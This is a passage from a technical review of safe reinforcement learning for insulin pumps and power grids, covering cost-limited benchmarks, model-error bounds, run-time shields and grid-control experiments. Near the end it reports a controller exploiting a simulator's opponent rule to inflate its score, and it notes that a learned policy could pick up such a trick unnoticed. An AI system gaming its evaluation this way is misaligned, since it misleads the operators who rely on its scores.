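Suppose each step is a five-minute insulin decision, so that an episode lasts about three and a half days, and each glucose reading below 70 mg/dL costs 1. Under policy A, the patient has low glucose for about two hours per episode, which is 2.5% of readings and within the 4% consensus limit. Under policy B, the patient usually has no low readings, but about once every 20 weeks has low glucose for three and a half days without a break. On a grid, policy A might overload a line for two hours in every 83. Policy B would occasionally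 overload it for 83 hours in a row if the line stayed connected, but protection equipment would disconnect it long before then, pushing its load onto other lines.

A short test might not reveal policy B's average cost. Ramanujam and colleagues used ten test episodes, in which policy B would have a 78% chance of incurring no cost. A single bad episode would raise the measured average to 100. The 128 episodes in CRAX would include at least one bad episode 96% of the time. But policy B would still pass about 60% of the time, because three or fewer bad episodes would keep the average below 25. Even if all 128 episodes went well, the upper bound on the rate of bad episodes would still be about 2.3% by the rule of three.

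Training can produce a policy that usually stays within its cost limit but sometimes exceeds it by a wide margin. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports 1,200 test episodes of a simulated car trained with PPO-Lagrangian on the Bullet Safety-Gym benchmark. The car stayed within the limit in about 79% of episodes, but in 13% its cost was more than four times the limit.

Other measures would separate policies A and B, but which policy looks safer depends on the measure. In the worst 2.5% of episodes, the average cost is 25 for policy A and 1,000 for policy B, so A looks safer. But every episode under policy A includes an unsafe step, compared with one in 40 under policy B. If patients recover from brief low glucose but not from days of it, policy A is the better choice. If a single unsafe step could kill someone, policy B is better, but neither is safe enough to use.

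*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that limits above zero suit quantities such as wear or battery use, where some amount is acceptable. It sets the limit for catastrophic failures at zero, which both policies would exceed.

### What else a passing score leaves open

Safety Gym does not grade violations by severity. It assigns a cost of 1 for brushing against a vase, for driving into a moving object at full speed, and for touching two obstacles at once. A grid controller scored this way would receive the same cost for a line at 101% of its rating as for a regional blackout. CRAX grades some costs by severity, for example by how far a robot's foot lands inside a forbidden area, but it still adds them into a single total.

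The limit of 25 also means different things in different benchmarks. In SafeOR-Gym's battery case, the cost is the total size of several kinds of violation over 24 hourly steps, so a limit of 25 does not mean violations 2.5% of the time.

**Harm during training.** Safety Gym's cost rate records unsafe steps during training, but a policy can pass regardless of how many there were. Even a run that averaged exactly 25 per episode would include 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million. At one step every five minutes, 10 million steps would take 95 years with one patient.

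In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot has to walk without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the limit on safety violations during training, although all four met it by the end. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Exceeding the limit does no direct harm in a simulator, but it could if a controller kept learning after a hospital installed it.

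In Safety Gym, the policy controlling the robot receives nearly all the information it needs to avoid collisions, though not every detail of the simulation. The robot senses obstacles through a simplified form of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. By default, the program calculates the readings directly from the objects' positions instead of tracing beams, so one obstacle does not hide another. An insulin controller, by contrast, may have to dose a patient who has not reported a meal.

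Policies in CRAX performed worse when they had to work from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods tested, including PPO, learned a useful policy. On the other three, the safe methods earned less reward and did not reliably stay within the limit. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) name incomplete observation as one of the main barriers to deploying the methods they cover.

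The standard Safety Gym tasks rearrange the obstacles in every episode but leave the robot's weight and motors unchanged. But a patient's response to insulin changes with exercise and illness, and a power grid behaves differently when a line is out for repair. Benchmarks can include such changes. For example, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers disturb a robot's control signals, sensor readings and inertia in a repeatable way.

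Ray and colleagues' 2019 benchmark draws its test layouts from the same random process as its training layouts. They randomised the layouts so that policies could not succeed by memorising a route, but they reserved none for testing and took their scores from the end of training. A pass therefore shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar objects, but gives no evidence about how it would handle an unprecedented event like the 2025 Iberian blackout.

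Scores can change between training and testing even when the task stays the same. In both of SafeOR-Gym's grid cases, the test cost of SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method, differed from its final training cost by more than 100, which is four times the budget.

Training results vary by chance, yet many papers train each method only a few times. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) originally averaged three runs, then repeated the evaluation with six and found largely the same pattern. But three runs are not always enough. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest version of every CRAX task to see how uncertainty shrank with more runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the interval was narrower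 than with all 20, so a researcher who stopped at three would have been too confident.

### What the benchmarks support

Researchers built these benchmarks to compare algorithms repeatably and with few resources, and did not offer them as certification. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's obstacles as inspired by real robot hazards but "not exact simulations" of them. They set no cost limit in the software, leaving that choice to whoever designs the system, and recommended a smaller set of six tasks for researchers with little computing power. Ji and colleagues likewise present Safety-Gymnasium as a way to evaluate and compare algorithms, although they hope it will lead to safer real-world applications. Tomilin and colleagues list CRAX's reliance on average cost among its limitations.

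Speed matters because a fair comparison takes hundreds of training runs. The full CRAX evaluation, which trained eight algorithms from scratch, took two weeks on one graphics processor. The CRAX paper estimates that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken almost a year. Hospitals could not allow even one such training run on patients.

In these benchmarks, a method that ignores cost rarely stays within the cost limit by chance. PPO did so in only three of CRAX's 24 task versions. Staying within the limit usually means giving up reward, sometimes most of it.

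There is also good evidence, from three separate teams working on different tasks, that some Lagrangian methods can keep average cost near a limit. PPO-Lagrangian did so in both Safety Gym and CRAX, and TRPO-Lag stayed within budget more often than any other method in SafeOR-Gym. But SAC-Lag and DDPG-Lag, which learn from stored records of earlier steps, met SafeOR-Gym's budget in only two cases and one case respectively.

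A clear failure on a benchmark can be more informative than a pass. If a method cannot keep its average cost within a limit with good sensors and unchanging physics, a developer has little reason to expect it to do better on a real grid. But poor settings can also make a sound method fail, so the developer should check the settings first.

Small differences in rank are less reliable. On CRAX's Push task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting, which controls how far each update can move the policy. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. A developer can use these benchmarks to draw up a shortlist of methods, but would have to tune and compare them again on a simulator of the actual patient or grid.

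## What mathematical guarantees and run-time safeguards cover

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning prove that a policy will stay within its limit, and some add a run-time safeguard that checks each action before it takes effect. Almost all of these proofs concern a model of the patient or the grid. Whether they hold for the real patient or grid depends on how wrong the model is, and an error too small to notice in one step can have a large effect over a month.

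### How model error becomes safety error

Suppose the same policy runs for H steps in a simulator and on a real grid, starting from the same state. At each step, the next state follows a different probability distribution in the simulator than on the real grid. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a line has a 1% chance of tripping in the simulator and a 3% chance on the real grid, the distance is at least 0.02.

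Assume that this distance never exceeds ε. As long as both runs are in the same state, the policy takes the same action in both. It is then mathematically possible to pair the random outcomes so that the next states match with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that the runs still match after H steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^H. If they have matched all the way, either both have failed or neither has. Only runs that have parted can make the two failure probabilities differ, so

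|P_real − P_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

A 30-day month of five-minute decisions has H = 8,640 steps. With ε = 10⁻⁵, Hε is 0.0864, so the real probability of failure could be up to 8.6 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A policy that fails in 1% of simulated months could fail in up to 9.6% of real ones.

Researchers call such results simulation lemmas. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) used the (1 − ε)^H argument to bound errors in predicted reward. They showed that nobody can improve on their bound by comparing two two-state systems, one that stays in a good state forever and one that leaves it with probability ε at each step. On a grid, this would correspond to a simulator that omits a hazard occurring on average once in 100,000 five-minute steps, or about once a year. The exact formula gives such a hazard an 8.3% chance of occurring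 in a given month, or roughly one in twelve.

Errors this small are hard to rule out. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 300,000 real observations of one action in one state, all without the hazard, to bound the hazard's probability at 10⁻⁵. At five minutes each, that is nearly three years of data.

The bound describes the worst case, which may not occur if the simulator is wrong mainly in states that the policy never reaches, or if it exaggerates the dangers. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the lemma that accounts for how often the policy visits each state. It suggests that improvement has to come from how developers train simulators, not from tighter mathematics. But training a policy in the simulator can also make matters worse, by steering the policy towards states where the simulator understates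 the danger.

Total variation is also a harsh measure. As Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, it equals 1 whenever two predictions do not overlap, however close they are. If the simulator always predicts a voltage of 1.030 and the real voltage is always 1.031, then ε is 1 and the bound is useless. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one prediction would have to shift to become the other, here 0.001. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, then for a fixed sequence of actions the error after n steps is at most

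Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

where K is the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference. Take a glucose forecast that goes wrong by up to 1 mg/dL every five minutes. With K = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 mg/dL. With K = 1.1, the bound is 21 mg/dL after an hour and 960 after four hours, which is no help to anyone. Long forecasts are therefore much easier to trust for a system that settles down by itself than for one close to instability, such as a grid after a fault.

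### Training with an uncertain model

Tests on real robots confirm that model error can cause a policy to violate a constraint. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged robot. The standard approach, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's physical settings so that the policy learns to handle many versions of the machine. Policies trained this way met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines.

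SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever different versions of the simulator disagree about the next state. Its policies stayed within the limit on both the car (five trials per policy) and the robot (ten per policy). These trials are good evidence about average cost on these tasks, but they are far too few to reveal rare failures.

SPiDR's mathematical guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the sim-to-real gap. Nobody can measure that gap without real data, so the method uses the differences between simulators' predictions as a proxy. In one simulated test, it worked even though the training simulator lacked some of the relevant physics. But if none of the simulated patients ever falls ill, the simulators may all make the same wrong prediction for a day when the real patient has flu.

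Two methods address policies that keep learning after deployment. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many plausible models of the system and require the policy to satisfy the constraint in every one. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train on a family of tasks, start each new task with a policy that is safe across the family, and improve it from there. Both teams prove that, with high probability, every policy they try along the way satisfies the constraint.

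Both proofs require the engineer to know a lot in advance. Vignola and colleagues assume a known bound on how far the real system departs from the initial model, and a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, for every system within that bound. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a single policy is safe, with some margin, in every possible task. For insulin, such a policy may not exist, because doses small enough to be safe for the most sensitive patient could leave a resistant patient with dangerously high glucose. Vignola and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on robot hardware, while Ni and Kamgarpour tested theirs only in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze of squares.

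### Limits stricter than an average

The guarantees for all three methods concern expected cost, so a policy that is usually harmless and occasionally disastrous can satisfy them. There are three stricter alternatives. Instantaneous constraints apply at every step. A chance constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit in at least a stated share of episodes. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%.

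Two example policies show how these limits differ. Policy A takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B takes 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| Cost at most 25 in 95% of episodes | Met (100%) | Met (97.5%) |
| Cost at most 25 in 99% of episodes | Met (100%) | Broken (97.5%) |
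| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | Met (25) | Broken (500) |
| No unsafe step | Broken | Broken |

A chance constraint depends on how many episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. Policy B would get the same result if its bad episodes had 26 unsafe steps instead of 1,000. CVaR reflects severity, but it takes more data to estimate, since 1,000 test episodes contain only 50 from the worst 5%.

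When a safety guarantee gives the probability that a limit holds at each step, the chance of at least one breach grows with the number of steps. Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and has a 99.99% chance of keeping the voltage within limits at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a 30-day month, the chance of at least one breach is 58%. Reducing that to 1% would require a breach probability of about one in a million at each step.

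The choice of cost function also matters. Su and colleagues describe a voltage controller whose cost function sums how far each point on the grid lies outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, where 1.00 is nominal voltage. One point at 1.10 then counts the same as five points at 1.06, although the single high voltage may be much more likely to trip equipment. Because the controller was trained with a Lagrangian method, they class its limit as soft, meaning that training encourages compliance but cannot guarantee it. They say that shields and some other methods that correct actions enforce hard limits, but warn that even these may fail on a real grid that differs from the model.

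### Shields computed from a formal model

Engineers often call any run-time safeguard a shield, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a narrower sense of the term. There, a shield is a table of permitted actions that a program works out in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the system. The program treats control as a game against the environment and permits an action only if the controller could still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever moves the environment made within the model. In the paper's example of a car driving towards a cliff, the shield makes the car slow down long before the edge, whereas a check on the next position alone would permit full speed until it was too late to brake.

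Such a shield guarantees that the system never breaks the rule during or after training, however the policy works, and it leaves the policy free to do anything else. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real system might do and the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

The work of building a shield depends on the size of the simplified model, which can leave out details that do not affect safety. The model can still be very large, since describing ten line loads with ten levels each takes ten billion states.

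A shield that rules out every possible path to failure can be too strict to use. On a grid where lightning might hit any line, it could block nearly every action. Researchers therefore build shields that accept a small probability of failure, but these lose some advantages of the strict version. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can hold the failure probability below a limit without interfering with some acceptable policies.

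A small example is enough to prove this. A coin toss sends the system to one of two states, and in each the controller can choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes failure. If the acceptable probability of failure is 50%, a policy that takes the dangerous action after only one of the two outcomes is acceptable, but a policy that takes it after both always fails. After heads, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done after tails, so to stop the policy that always fails, it must also block at least one of the acceptable policies.

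Heck and colleagues also examined a common design that blocks an action only if it raises the risk of failure by more than a set factor. This design does not guarantee any particular level of safety, because the risks it permits can add up. They propose shields that start out restrictive and permit more actions as they process logs of past decisions. These shields keep the failure probability below the limit, but they may need very large logs before they permit many actions.

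All of these shields rely on known probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities from samples and build a shield that is safe for every value within the margin of error. The true probability of failure then stays below the chosen limit with 95% confidence. In experiments on small simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man, shields built this way met the safety threshold. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed it when samples were few.

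The researchers collected from 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With too few samples in one version of Pac-Man, the margins of error were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. More samples solved the problem, but they came from a simulator that could try any action in any state, which no hospital could allow with patients. Sampling also cannot rule out an event that has never been seen, so the method assumes either that engineers know every possible transition or that no possible transition is rarer than a stated probability.

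### Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula for how close the system is to its limit. At each step, the safeguard checks that the proposed action will not use up the remaining room too quickly. For a voltage v with an upper limit of 1.05, one such condition is

1.05 − v_next ≥ (1 − η)(1.05 − v)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, one step may use at most half the remaining room. If the proposed action breaks the condition, the safeguard substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. For many systems this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

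If the model is right and a permitted action always exists, a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it, a property Kushwaha and Biron call forward invariance. The check scales well, but finding a valid barrier function for a large, nonlinear system is hard. Equipment limits can leave no action that satisfies the barrier condition, and the system may get stuck at a safe point without completing its task. Kushwaha and Biron list both as open problems. Su and colleagues count barrier functions among the methods that only encourage compliance, which is accurate when the function just adds a penalty during training.

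A predictive safety filter needs no such formula because it plans ahead. Before allowing an action, it searches for a sequence of further actions that keeps every predicted state within limits and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. If it finds none, it changes the proposed action as little as possible to make such a sequence available. Once the filter has found one complete plan, it can follow the rest of that plan if a later search fails. With an accurate model, or known bounds on its errors, this fallback guarantees safety at every later step.

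The filter must solve a planning problem at every decision, and Vignola and colleagues cite the amount of computation online planning requires as a drawback. This is a minor problem for a pump with five minutes per decision but a serious one for a large grid with nonlinear equations and little time. A pump that uses model predictive control already has most of the software such a filter needs, so a developer would have to show that adding a learned policy brings enough benefit to justify it.

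### Switching to a trusted backup controller

Another safeguard uses a simple controller that engineers already trust as a backup. Before each action from the learned policy takes effect, a program checks whether the backup could still return the system to a known safe region afterward. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise the backup takes over. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the check, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

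Early versions assumed exact knowledge of how the system behaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes that assumption by learning a model with uncertainty estimates. The check passes only if almost the whole range of likely outcomes stays within limits and ends in the safe region. The risks tolerated at each step add up, as they do in the model-error bound. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per step over 1,000 steps, the method guarantees only a 90% chance of a run without a violation.

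At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli's safeguard prevented all violations on all ten tasks in the main comparison. It allowed violations early in training, before the learned model was accurate. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on several tasks, but on some it was never safe. On the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the safeguard kept the robot upright by intervening at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing.

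Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller, which could keep the robot safe only in a small region. Finding the largest possible region takes a lot of computation. The standard exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, divides each quantity into steps and checks every combination. With 100 steps each, four quantities give 100 million combinations and eight give 10¹⁶. The researchers instead use simple linear backup controllers, for which faster methods exist.

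Medicine and power grids both have natural candidates for a backup, such as an approved insulin algorithm or the fixed voltage curve in a solar inverter. However, the proof requires a region in which the backup is known to keep the particular system safe. Good clinical trial results show that an insulin algorithm works well for most people, but they don't identify the combinations of glucose, food and active insulin from which it can always recover.

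### A voltage shield with a wrong model

A voltage shield can apply its check correctly and still approve an unsafe action if the grid model is wrong. In a simple example, the voltage is 1.00 per unit and the limit is 1.05. The learned controller proposes to let a solar plant feed more power into the grid, and the model predicts that this will raise the voltage by 0.045 to 1.045, so the shield allows it. But the grid is 20% more sensitive than the model assumes, so the voltage rises by 0.054 to 1.054 and exceeds the limit.

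If engineers know that the sensitivity could be up to 20% higher, they can require

1.2 × predicted rise ≤ 1.05 − 1.00

The largest permitted rise is then 0.0417, so the shield must reject any action with a predicted voltage above 1.0417. This safety margin of 0.0083 would have prevented the breach.

The margin reduces solar output. Suppose the model predicts that each extra megawatt raises the voltage by 0.01. Without a margin, the shield would allow up to 5 MW of extra power. With a margin for a 20% error, it would allow 4.17 MW, one sixth less. Over four sunny hours, the plant could lose 3.3 MWh. If the model was right, losing that power made the grid no safer that day. A margin for a 50% error would cut the maximum by a third. If engineers allow for a 20% error but the true error is 30%, the voltage can still exceed its limit, reaching 1.054.

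Moving in smaller steps can replace some of this margin. Under the barrier condition with η = 0.5, the first action may raise the predicted voltage by only 0.025. The actual rise is 0.030, so the voltage reaches 1.030. After measuring again, the controller may use half of the remaining room, and the next two steps bring the voltage to 1.042 and 1.047. Each step uses 60% of the remaining room instead of the predicted 50%, which still keeps the voltage below the limit. This approach is slower, taking 15 minutes to reach 1.047 at five minutes a step. It also requires the voltage to settle between steps, with no other disturbance pushing it up.

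### When no safe action remains

A guarantee that assumes the system starts in a safe state provides little assurance once an outside event has pushed the system out of that state. If a generator trips and the voltage jumps to 1.07 per unit, there may be no action that brings it below 1.05 by the next step. Two limits can also conflict. A person with type 1 diabetes who has a build-up of ketones and falling glucose may need both insulin and sugar, but an insulin pump can deliver only the insulin.

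Designers must decide in advance what the safeguard does in such cases. It can choose the action with the smallest predicted violation, hand over to a backup controller or alert a person. Shutting down is not always an acceptable default, as the Iberian blackout showed when power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Counting how often the safeguard blocked an action doesn't measure whether its emergency choices were good.

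### Wrong readings and delayed effects

A safeguard can mismeasure the current state as well as mispredict the next one. In the voltage example, if the meter reads 1.00 when the true voltage is 1.01, an action that uses the full allowance under the 20% margin would take the voltage to 1.06. Allowing for both measurement and prediction errors would reduce the permitted rise to 0.033, a third less than with no margin.

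This works only for errors of a known size. Goodall and Belardinelli's method, for example, allows for small random noise in the sensors but not for a sensor that is stuck or steadily drifting. A second, independent sensor or a check for impossible changes could reveal such a fault, though a slow drift might pass the check.

When actions take effect slowly, a shield must look much further ahead. Suppose a person's glucose is 150 mg/dL, and three units of insulin already injected have yet to act. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL and the person eats nothing, glucose will fall to 30, which is dangerously low. A shield that checked only the next reading might predict 145 and allow another dose. By the time it predicted a reading below 70, stopping the pump would be too late, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

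The check therefore has to include active insulin and cover the hours it works. Four hours is 48 steps, long enough for small forecasting errors to grow and for the person to eat, exercise or fall ill. An insulin limiter designed for the worst case of all of these would rarely allow a dangerous dose, but it would often withhold insulin the person needed.

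## Experiments on simulated power grids

Grid simulators test learned controllers against the physical limits of lines and generators, so they are closer to the intended use than robot benchmarks are. In these tests, plain reinforcement learning for switching lines and substations works on a very small grid but fails on larger ones. It has done better at correcting voltages. The strongest switching results come from controllers built largely from conventional engineering methods.

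### Grid2Op and its competitions

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. Each step represents five minutes. The controller can switch lines on or off, move equipment between the two busbars of a substation, or change generator output. Grid2Op then solves the power-flow equations and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps. The episode ends if demand goes unmet or part of the grid splits off. Some scenarios include planned maintenance and an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning, to imitate storms and equipment failures.

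In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), and Grid2Op became their platform. The competitions began with a small test grid and later included rounds on trust in 2021 and carbon neutrality in 2022 and 2023, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Zetto and colleagues describe a shift among the leading entries from policies that react directly to the state of the grid to ones that learn in stages or search ahead through possible actions. Many also contain hand-written rules. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes one agent, adapted from the 2023 winner, as highly specialised engineering for a single grid.

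### RL2Grid

Competition entries are hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and short list of actions. *RL2Grid* gives every method the same tasks. Its main measure is the survival rate, the share of a simulated month that passes before the grid collapses. Staff from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz worked on the benchmark with university researchers.

A grid with 118 substations has more than 72,000 possible switching actions, so the benchmark makes the task easier by offering only 50 at its easiest level, chosen because they kept the grid running longest in earlier simulations. The results below are for that level and are averages over five training runs of PPO, which does not use safety costs, with at most 48 hours of computing per run.

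| Grid | Disruptions | Plain PPO | PPO, idle below 95% | PPO, restore layout below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Maintenance, random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | Maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Maintenance, random outages | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the three larger grids, plain PPO lasted between one and two days. The two right-hand columns show results with added rules based on how operators work. Under the idle rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The other rule uses these quiet periods to return substations to their original layout one at a time. On the 14-substation grid, the idle rule also raised the survival rate of DQN, an older algorithm, from 0.07 to 0.86, and it mattered more than the choice between DQN and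 PPO.

Even a survival rate of 0.99 is far from what a real grid needs. If collapses come halfway through the month on average, about 2% of months end in one. That is a blackout roughly every four years, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 270 times the rate of one blackout in 1,000 years.

*RL2Grid* also tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on the smallest grid, under two separate constraints. One allowed no unmet demand and no splitting of the grid. The other capped the total number of overloads and automatic disconnections. The method controlled the grid poorly under both constraints and often violated them. Its overloads were worse than those of the policies trained without constraints.

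*RL2Grid* suggests that the constraints made the task harder to learn. A cost limit of zero is especially awkward for a Lagrangian method because cost can never fall below zero, so the standard update rule can raise the penalty weight but never lower it. The penalty may eventually outweigh the reward for keeping the grid running. The 48-hour cap may also have contributed, since some of the unconstrained methods did worse than expected too.

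### Newer and better scores

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, divides the grid among several controllers, each responsible for a group of substations. It scores the trained controllers on two years of test data. On the 14-substation grid, a multi-controller version of PPO survived 79% of the month, a single PPO controller 38%, and a controller that did nothing 18%. The four Lagrangian versions survived 19%, 4%, 4% and 1%, so three of them did worse than the controller that did nothing.

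Some of those Lagrangian controllers kept their total costs low, but a low total can reflect an early blackout, because a grid that collapses on the second day has little time to accumulate overloads.

The idle rule, which helped so much in *RL2Grid*, cut survival to about 0.20 when several controllers shared the grid. Marchesini and colleagues think it gave the controllers too few chances to learn switching moves that need coordination. On the 118-substation grid, their best method still failed at switching. Results there were better for adjusting generators and batteries, where PPO reached a survival of 0.67 in week-long episodes, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for a simple rule that reconnects lines.

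The best recent result on a grid of that size came from a controller with no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes this controller, which was an entry to the 2026 L2RPN competition. When a line comes under strain, the controller collects promising switching actions from a library and uses an optimisation program to propose changes in generation. It then simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 unseen week-long scenarios, which is about one collapse every 11 weeks. If weeks were independent, it would get through four in a row about 68% of the time. Nearly all its decisions took less than 0.8 seconds.

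Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding three learned components. One proposed extra actions and another ranked the candidate actions, but neither brought a detectable benefit. The third, a policy that chose actions directly, did worse after training than before. They caution that these results apply to the models they tried and may not hold for learned control in general.

Part of the team's score comes from a quirk in how the competition's opponent attacks. The opponent cancels a planned attack on a region if any of the lines it could target there is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each of three regions. Over 764 practice scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from damaging others, and it would leave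 less redundancy for the next failure. The team reports this openly, but a reinforcement learning policy could learn the same trick during training without anyone noticing.

Other researchers still work on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained 55 controllers on it for *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, and for one design they averaged only the three "successful" runs out of five. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses the same grid. According to LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation for the energy industry, a realistic model of the French transmission network has about 7,000 buses, or connection points.

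### The ISO New England voltage study

Learned controllers have a better record on voltage control. For *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. They studied whether a controller trained on an inaccurate model still works and whether it can handle outages that were not in its training data, both of which worry operators.

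The first experiment used a 14-bus grid and a synthetic 200-bus grid. Shi and colleagues altered the impedance of the lines, which determines how much voltages change as power flows. Two versions had an error in a single line, of 8% in one and 20% in the other, and a third had a random error of up to 20% either way in every line. The controllers trained for 10,000 episodes on a faulty model and then ran for 5,000 on the accurate one. They still brought voltages back to between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, usually in one step, although the errors affected how well they limited energy losses.

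The second experiment used a simplified version of ISO New England's own model, with about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. A controller trained on 20 chosen outages, each removing one or two components. In 5,000 test scenarios with 10 new outages, it corrected every voltage violation in a single step.

The controller may tolerate model error because its actions are meant to bring the voltage well inside the allowed band. Suppose the voltage is 1.07 and the controller takes an action that should lower it by 0.05, to 1.02. If the true effect is 20% larger or smaller, the voltage still ends between 1.01 and 1.03, which is within the band. The same percentage error could leave the voltage outside the band if the action were meant to bring it only to the edge.

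The 5,000 scenarios share only 10 outages, so they provide limited evidence about how the controller handles new outages. A grid with 3,400 branches has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of branch outages. The team chose the 10 for variety and difficulty, but even if they had drawn them at random, ten successes would be compatible with failure on up to 26% of all outages. The study also never combined the two problems, so it does not show how a controller trained on a faulty model would handle an unfamiliar outage.

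Both experiments were steady-state simulations. After each action, the program calculated where the voltages would settle, skipping the seconds in between. A real generator might disconnect during those seconds, and the grid would then never reach the calculated state. The reward depended on voltages and, in some tests, on energy losses or equipment use, so the controller had no direct incentive to avoid overloading a line. Shi and colleagues compared learning algorithms with one another but not with optimal power flow.

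A later study, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026), found parameter errors far more damaging. It modelled a real local network in northern Germany with invented future demand. The controller cuts back solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps to relieve the network, but it can observe and control only 10% of the connection points. It removed 98.9% of the total size of the violations when trained on accurate line data, but only 79.6% when the line data had random errors, typically of 5%. With those errors, the number of cases with a remaining violation rose from 60 to 301, out of 726.

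Two differences probably account for much of the contrast. Hoppe's controller has to infer most of the network from a few readings, and those inferences depend on the line data it trained with. It also earns more reward for cutting less power, which encourages it to stop just inside the voltage limit, where a small error can cause a violation. In the faulty model the lowest voltages were too high, so the controller did too little. The software that detects violations missed 9.2% of them, up from 0.3%. Hoppe and colleagues tested only one set of random errors, and another set might have done more or less harm.

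### A shielded policy on Grid2Op

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a run-time shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its capacity, the shield replaces it with a do-nothing action. The full system combines this shield with a hierarchical policy that chooses from a short list of high-level actions and leaves the feasibility check to the layer below.

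Malik trained the controllers on the 14-substation grid, then forced a line out of service and ran 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average vetoes by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Blocking bad actions tripled survival, but lines under the shielded plain policy still reached 114% of capacity on average, even though Malik presents the shield as a hard guarantee. After an outage, doing nothing can itself lead to an overload, and a shield whose only fallback is to do nothing cannot prevent it.

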